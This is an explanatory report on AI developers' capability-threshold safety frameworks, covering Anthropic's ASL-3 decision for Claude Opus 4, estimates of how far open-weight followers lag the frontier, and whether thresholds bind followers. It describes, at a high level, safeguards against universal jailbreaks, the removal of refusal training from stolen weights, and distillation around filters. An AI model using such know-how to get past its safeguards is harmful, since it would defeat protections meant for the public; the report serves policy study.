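# Capability-threshold safety frameworks for AI developers behind the frontier

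## How if-then safety frameworks work

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an AI company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and how it will respond if it finds them. These are capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through producing a biological weapon or automating attacks on computer networks. Most frameworks rest on promises of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place." Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls these promises if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

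Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The companies with the most capable models wrote the early frameworks. Several later adopters, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, build less capable models.

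### The parts of a framework

A framework starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. Karnofsky's example is a model that acts as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Someone with the right experience could make certain of these weapons on a modest budget, but few people have that experience, and very few of those want to use it this way. A model that advised as well as a human expert would make the expertise available to anyone with access to the model, including people who want to make such weapons.

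The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. He says a model crosses it if the model's advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

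*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares thresholds based on computing power, risk and capability, the main options. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to produce the same abilities. A limit on risk itself, stated as a probability and a size of harm, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use such limits, but they have decades of accident data and AI developers have almost none. Most frameworks use capability, which is a compromise between the two. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds can miss the context in which people will use a model.

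Evaluations test where a model stands relative to the threshold. The ideal experiment would give determined novices a model and a laboratory, and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes such as laboratory work on a harmless organism, written planning exercises or sets of expert questions. Most of these are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorised similar problems. Some companies therefore act when a model comes near the threshold, before it crosses.

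The safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, make it hard for users to get dangerous help from the model. Security measures protect the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. A developer that keeps its weights private needs both, because anyone who obtains the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model without the filters.

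The last part is a promise to delay. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot yet provide the safeguards should not deploy a model with the tripwire capability, or even store one. In practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

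### A worked example: Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026; METR's *Published company policies* lists versions from 1.0 to 3.4.) All previous Claude models had run under the baseline, ASL-2, which involved training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves.

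ASL-3 became necessary at a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the point where a model could substantially help people with only a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use such weapons. The threat model concerns long projects. Making these weapons takes knowledge and skill, and attempts often fail, so a model would do most damage by helping repeatedly over a long period. Single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin, matter much less.

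Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the threshold. But that model had improved on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and the company expected later models to come close to the threshold. It decided to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model before it knew whether it would need them.

Anthropic then tested two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its *System Card* (2025) separates rule-out tests, where a poor result shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where a strong result shows that it has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. In one such trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources; the others also had a Claude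 model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Dividing each Claude group's average by the control group's gives the "uplift" in the first row below.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial, uplift over control group | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
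| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

These results are inconclusive. Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8× mark, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the knowledge questions. But the groups were tiny, and the reported margins were ±13 points for both the control and Opus 4 groups. The uplift would have reached 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. One virology score exceeded the rule-in mark. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who spent three days probing the models, saw substantially increased risk in parts of the weapons pathway, although Opus 4 still made errors that would have stopped many actors.

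Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, explains that the stronger ASL-3 standard applies when a model reaches the capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic must therefore show that a model is safe enough before applying the lower standard. It could not show this for Opus 4, so it activated ASL-3 provisionally and kept the right to withdraw it if later tests were reassuring.

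Anthropic did make the claim for Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2. This was a judgement call, because both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own scheme calls for additional evaluation. The company relied on the evidence as a whole, including the low uplift and Deloitte's view that the model performed much like its predecessor. One Anthropic team wrote a report on the models' capabilities, another criticised it, and the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Outside experts tested the models and gave advice but had no vote.

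The safeguards were expensive. For deployment, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate language models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. Their main target was the universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's protections across many requests. The company also paid outsiders to find such methods, monitored conversations after the fact, and prepared to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. The classifiers added to the computing cost of running Claude and sometimes blocked innocent questions, though vetted users with legitimate work could get exemptions. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes the weights slow to steal because the files are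 very large. Anthropic designed these controls against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups and did not promise that they would stop a determined government.

Because the safeguards were in place at launch, Anthropic did not have to act on its promise to delay. The episode is good evidence that a framework can get a company to prepare expensive safeguards early, but much weaker evidence about what a company does when the safeguards are not ready and a competitor is about to release.

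Anthropic was not the only company in this position. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the concept in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include the best-known American laboratories as well as Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu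 in China. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by early 2025. They also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had issued documents of a different kind. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a full framework. It was also urging DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers that had not signed, to do the same.

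The frameworks cover many of the same risks. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve, all but Cohere's, address biological or chemical weapons. Ten address cyberattacks, and six address AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. A few also cover large-scale manipulation or the loss of human control over a model.

Frameworks that share headings can still set different triggers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI defines its "High" level by what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the additional harm expected. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed either threshold,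 because companies tend to rely on private tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored all twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will do or to establish whether it did what it promised. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Bengio and colleagues also point out that there are still no standardised external audits.

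Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments in 2024 was partly political. People who thought dangerous capabilities were imminent and people who thought they might never arrive could accept the same promise, because the second group expected it to require little beyond testing. Companies would also know which protections to build and by when, and regulators could copy what had been tried in practice. But he did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, because they would not keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. A given capability also gets cheaper to produce over time, which brings in more developers and makes it less likely that they all follow the same rules. Careful companies could then lose ground to careless ones. As a partial remedy, the Carnegie Endowment essay suggests an escape clause that would release a company from its promises if a rival that had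 made no such promises came close to building more capable models.

That compromise depends on nobody knowing when, or whether, the dangerous capability will appear. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after the leaders have. By then, the capability exists, other companies have tested for it, and a misuser may already be able to get it elsewhere. This raises three questions. Do these promises bind followers, meaning that followers make sacrifices they would not otherwise have made? Should a follower wait until its own tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or should it tie its trigger to the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached, and act on capabilities already demonstrated in leading models? How do followers' promises affect the race between developers, and how do they affect the safety floor, the weakest protection a misuser must overcome among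 all the accessible models with a given dangerous capability?

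## What it means to be behind the frontier

To measure how far behind a follower is, researchers usually start with its model's test score and find the earliest date on which a leader's model scored at least as well. The lag is the time from that date to the release of the follower's model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

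By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind. The lag measures how long ago the leaders had the follower's level of skill, and the gap in score measures how much better the leaders are today. Neither shows how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, and months do not convert into points at a steady rate. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is also eight points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

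A model's lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days only because a month had passed.

A safety framework needs a slightly different number, which is how long after the leader a follower crosses a particular capability threshold. Suppose a leader scores 50 in January and 60 in August, and a follower jumps from 45 to 60 in November. The follower's model is three months behind, but if the dangerous capability appears at a score of 50, the leader had it ten months before the follower. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures gaps this second way. At one threshold it gives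 a gap of about ten months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although the model was closer to the frontier than that.

### Estimates of the lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has produced some of the most careful estimates. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability.

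CAISI estimated the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the observed results, giving each domain equal weight. On its scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro's closest match among earlier leading models was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

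DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of only two months, with V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included two whose questions are not public, which makes them harder to train on. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The estimated lag therefore differed by six months depending on the choice of tests. A developer behind the frontier could use this to appear level with the leaders in its marketing while describing itself as well behind them in its safety documents.

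Cyber has more estimates of the gap than any other dangerous domain. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might manage to those for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months earlier. The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. On a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute puts less weight on the range result because it has few ranges, and because a model may stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

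In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise results from the cyber version of Epoch AI's index. UK AISI also returned to the question in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), using three new ranges with stronger defences. The table compares these estimates. Where a source names only the matching model, the lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

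| Source | Date | Follower's model | Skill tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
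| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| UK AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | 4–5 months |

The two July rows for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to the newer Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

A trend is hard to read from these numbers because each source uses its own tests and its own rule for matching models. Within a single method, the evidence is mixed. The British institute found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, and in December judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's estimates, shows the general lag growing from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

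Every row describes the best follower available at the time, so most followers must be further behind. Amazon is one of the twelve companies with a safety framework, and its Ergo model led the American open-weight models in December 2026. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Level in biology, far behind in cyber

A single lag can also hide large differences between domains, as Meta's Muse Spark shows. Meta released the model in April 2026. On Epoch AI's general index it scored 155.1, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), which was two months older. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* breaks the comparison down by type of risk:

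| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (biology) | 54.4 | 51.9 | – |
| VCT (virology) | 49.7 | 49.5 | – |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 87.3 | 77.5 | – |
| HPCT (biology) | 55.7 | 63.0 | – |
| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 65.4 | – | 93.0 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 43.5 | – | 66.6 |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-step attacks) | 0.0 | 11.0 | – |

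In biology, Muse Spark was roughly level with GPT-5.4, ahead on some tests and behind on others. Meta gives no biology scores for Opus 4.6 because it refused too many of the questions. In cyber, Muse Spark was far behind. Meta rated Muse Spark's biology risk as high before safeguards and its cyber risk as "moderate or lower".

The cyber comparisons are imperfect because Meta took its rivals' scores from their own reports. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 CyBench challenges, while Meta ran Muse Spark on all 40. This difference cannot explain the gap, because Opus 4.6 would still have scored about 86 if it had failed the other three. The CyScenarioBench comparison is less reliable, because OpenAI used an earlier version with 11 scenarios and Meta used one with 10.

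Moonshot's Kimi K3 was even more lopsided. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported in July that K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how K3 did when asked to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step network attack, K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5.

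But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. A model far behind the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier is well past the level of capability at which the danger begins.

### Models that leaders hold back

Most of these comparisons use only models that the public can buy or download. Raschka points out that leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the gap between private and public models can be large. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. In CAISI's July tests of attack-building, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, about 19 points behind the best public model (40.7) and 36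 behind Mythos Preview (57.2), the best model CAISI had tested.

Followers also hold models back. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag between public releases is accurate if leaders and followers wait equally long, but it makes followers look closer than they are if leaders wait longer. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so they can measure a company's lag behind the public frontier much better than its lag behind its rivals' best work.

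The head start from holding a model back may also be short. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's cyber index is broadly consistent with their account, with GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with close to the capability Anthropic had restricted was available for download.

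### How followers catch up

Falling costs are one reason the lag is months and not years. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a follower four months behind could offer the same performance for a bit over 40% of the original price. One pair of models in the British institute's cyber tests fits this estimate closely. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, four months newer, cost $6.12. In another pair, the cost fell much further than the trend predicts, from $12.50 for Opus 4.5 to $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is five months newer.

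These costs are for running a model, which a follower must first train. Training also seems to be getting cheaper, although the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate is eleven times as large for GPT-5, which was released five months earlier and scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5, and 86 times as large for xAI's Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative, so the ratios could be well off.

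Published methods save followers from repeating a leader's failed experiments. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025. DeepSeek released the weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model to reason, and later followers could build on both. Progress can also be quick once a developer has a good base model, which is the product of the first and largest stage of training. Z.ai used the same base for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, according to its model page, *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by about two months, and the later training alone more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting software flaws.

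A follower can also learn directly from a leader's model through distillation, which means collecting the stronger model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get such answers independently, and outsiders find it hard to prove that it happened. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the claim remains unproven.

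A developer that distils a leading model can copy only the answers it can obtain, and filters on the leading American models block some of the most dangerous ones. A distilled model might therefore pick up a leader's general ability without its hacking skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's poor cyber results, though nobody has shown this. A follower also cannot distil a model it cannot use, so distillation can bring it close to the public frontier but probably not past it.

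### Hard cases

A model is "behind" the frontier in a stated domain on a given date. A developer is a "follower" in that domain if its most capable model in the domain is behind on that date.

Z.ai was a follower that arguably took the lead in one dangerous skill. In August 2026 GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws in real software. Z.ai also said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did worse than Western models on other security tests, and by October it was 11 points behind the leaders on Epoch AI's cyber index. Whether Z.ai counts as a leader therefore depends on how narrowly we define the domain, and it makes sense to define it as narrowly as the capability threshold in question. Z.ai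 may well have been the leader that month for a threshold on finding unknown flaws, with no stronger rival's test results to rely on, but it was a follower for a threshold on complete attacks. Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", so a developer may not know in advance whether it will be a leader or a follower at a given threshold.

A leading developer's small models are easier to classify. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, and CAISI scored it at 749, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI was not a follower, because it had already built and tested a larger, stronger model and could reuse the safeguards designed for it. DeepSeek had not built a stronger model before V4 Pro.

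The last case is a developer whose position changes between tests. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, narrowly above the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7. Both differences are well within the index's margin of error, so it is unclear whether the lead changed at all. Google then fell further back, and in October its Gemini 4 Argon came within three points of the top, the closest it had been since February. A company in Google's position could truthfully call itself a follower when it starts training a model and be a leader by the time it releases that model.

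## When a threshold binds a follower

An if-then commitment binds a developer, making it do something costly that it would not otherwise have done, only when four conditions hold:

1. The developer's model reaches the capability threshold.
2. The developer's tests detect this.
3. The required safeguards go beyond what the developer would have done anyway.
4. Breaking or rewriting the promise has a cost.

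A promise can be unlikely to bind even if each of its conditions is likely to hold. If each of four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the promise would bind about 24% of the time.

Some followers never build a model that reaches their own thresholds, and their frameworks require little of them beyond testing. The wording of a threshold can also put it out of a follower's reach. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, has three risk levels. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, such as a small group with little skill succeeding at complex biological work. Meta chooses outcomes that nobody could currently bring about without general-purpose AI, so a model can be "high" risk even if a rival's model already provides the same help. The top level, "critical", applies if merely developing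 the model is dangerous, or if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Followers are less likely to reach this level because their models will rarely be the only ones that enable a threat scenario.

Tests can miss a dangerous capability, in which case the promise has no effect. They can also lead to safeguards on a model that has not crossed the threshold, because some developers apply safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a crossing. Anthropic did so on this basis with Claude Opus 4, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark.

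Outsiders will find it hardest to judge whether a company adopted its safeguards because of its promise, since nobody can observe what it would have done without one. This is particularly hard to judge for followers, because leaders have already shown that refusal training and filters work reasonably well. That makes these safeguards easier to copy, and it makes a follower more likely to have copied them anyway.

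A company's promise describes only its current plans if the company can rewrite it without consequences. Those consequences might be public criticism, unhappy staff, lost customers or, for some developers, legal penalties. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year and can change both the tests and the thresholds. But it promises a public safety report for each major release, which makes it harder to break the framework's commitments quietly.

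### The case that thresholds are idle for followers

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that a follower's threshold is idle, meaning that the safeguards it triggers prevent no harm:

1. Developers set the thresholds at capabilities that no model had.
2. Followers reach those capabilities only after leaders do.
3. By then, such capabilities are already available.
4. So the follower's safeguards prevent nothing.

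A threshold can bind a follower even if it is idle, because the follower might have to spend a great deal on filters that stop nobody. A company that believed the argument would have a good reason to rewrite its promise, so the argument could make promises less binding even if it is wrong. Even if the three premises are true, the final step also depends on what we compare the follower's model with.

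Developers set the early thresholds at capabilities that no model had, but later frameworks are different. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the company's current framework on 8 April 2026, the same day Meta announced Muse Spark, a model it rated as high risk under that framework. Anthropic had activated stronger protections against biological misuse almost eleven months earlier. A developer that writes a threshold this late knows it will need the safeguards almost immediately. The age of an older threshold has no bearing on whether crossing it is dangerous.

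A follower needs some plan for reaching a threshold first, because a developer may not know in advance whether it will lead or follow in a given domain, as Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 shows. Companies also set their thresholds differently, so a follower could cross its own before any leader has crossed the equivalent one in the leader's framework. It would then have no earlier safeguards or test results to copy.

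The most important premise, the one about availability, conflates three situations: a capability may exist only inside a leader's company, be available to the public with safeguards, or be available without them. The argument holds only in the third. If a leader has released its model with effective filters, the follower's model may be the first that people can freely misuse.

For example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so most misusers could not use its cyber capabilities for about five months, until a comparable model was available for download.

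The premise holds better in biology. Meta measured how often its assistant, Meta AI (which runs on Muse Spark), three leading models and two open-weight models refused dangerous requests. Biosecurity experts thought a model should refuse the virology and pathogen questions in the table.

| Requests refused (%) | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
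| BioTIER (biological weapons) | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.7 | 61.5 | 21.2 | 13.3 |
| Virology questions | 86.7 | 47.6 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Human pathogen questions | 94.3 | 73.6 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chemical agents | 99.4 | 97.6 | 88.4 | 96.6 | 86.6 | 66.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more than 90% of the virology and pathogen questions, so even the leaders' safeguards had large gaps. The comparison somewhat favours Meta, which tested its own finished product but used its rivals' models through developer interfaces that may lack some of their consumer apps' protections. A developer might also choose to answer laboratory questions, because many scientists ask them for good reasons, and monitor for suspicious accounts instead of refusing. But the two open-weight models refused none of these questions, and nobody can monitor a model that someone misuses on their own computers.

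Answering questions is also easier than guiding someone through a whole weapons project. The table is therefore good evidence that dangerous knowledge was already available in April 2026, but weaker evidence that the full capability was available.

### A leader at month 0 and a follower at month 9

Suppose a leader's model crosses a biological threshold in month 0, and the leader releases it with effective filters. A follower's model crosses the same threshold in month 9. A third developer, which has no framework, releases an equally capable model without safeguards in month 14.

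Until month 9, only a few people have unguarded access: some of the leader's staff, anyone who steals the weights, and anyone skilled enough to defeat the filters. The table shows when everyone else gets it, which depends on the follower. This assumes that the follower keeps its weights private and that, without a framework, it would add no safeguards.

| Case | Follower releases | Public has unguarded access | Unguarded months prevented |
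|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | Month 9 | From month 9 | 0 |
| Framework, safeguards ready | Month 9 | From month 14 | 5 |
| Framework, safeguards three months late | Month 12 | From month 14 | 5 |
| Framework, tests miss the crossing until month 11 | Month 9 | Months 9–11, then from month 14 | 3 |
| Framework, but the third developer releases in month 6 | Month 9 | From month 6 | 0 |

Let *F* be the month from which the follower either guards its finished model or holds it back, and let *U* be the month in which someone else first releases an unguarded one. The follower then prevents max(0, *U* − *F*) months of unguarded access. The result is the same whether the leader crossed the threshold nine months or two years ago, provided that its filters have held. The sceptic is right only if someone else has already released an unguarded model, or if the leader's filters are so weak that its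 own model counts as one.

The promise binds most clearly when the safeguards are late, because the follower gives up three months of sales and an outsider could see that it had waited. When the safeguards are ready on time, the same benefit to the public might have nothing to do with the framework. If the follower would have built the filters anyway, they would have prevented the five months of unguarded access even without the promise.

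The example also shows why detection matters more for some followers than for others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters in month 11, after it discovers its mistake. If it had released the weights in month 9, it could not get them back, so discovering the mistake in month 11 would be too late.

### Why Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk"

Muse Spark is a useful real case because Meta was behind the leaders, had a framework, and decided that its model had reached a threshold. The Decoder placed it just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at launch, although in biology it was roughly level with them. (Meta's position has since changed. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, described the company as having caught up by October.)

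The first of Meta's two kinds of chemical and biological tests covered skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as fixing failed laboratory procedures and designing DNA fragments. Muse Spark scored well above experts on the practical biology questions. Meta took this as a sign that the model had the basic skills for dangerous work, but could not tell what score would mean that the model made a real difference to an attacker.

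Meta and the consultancy Faculty wrote 44 harder tasks about the steps where attackers tend to fail, covering chemical weapons, biological weapons and operational matters such as planning and avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it averaged at least 50% of the points and "likely enabling" if it averaged at least 70%. It ran the same tasks on three unnamed open-weight models. The table shows how many tasks each model averaged at least 50% on.

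| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Operational execution | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

(Model C has fewer tasks because it refused some of them.)

The lack of internet access and other tools, which a real user might have, probably made these scores too low. Two other features of the test could have made them too high. The experts had listed critical failures, errors that would ruin an attempt, but Meta left these out of the scores because the experts disagreed about how to define them. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still contain a fatal mistake. Meta also used open model A to mark all the answers, including that model's own.

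A separate group of consultants read some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a threat scenario, which was enough for a "high" rating. The evidence seems to meet this cautious standard, but it does not prove that an amateur could build a weapon with Muse Spark.

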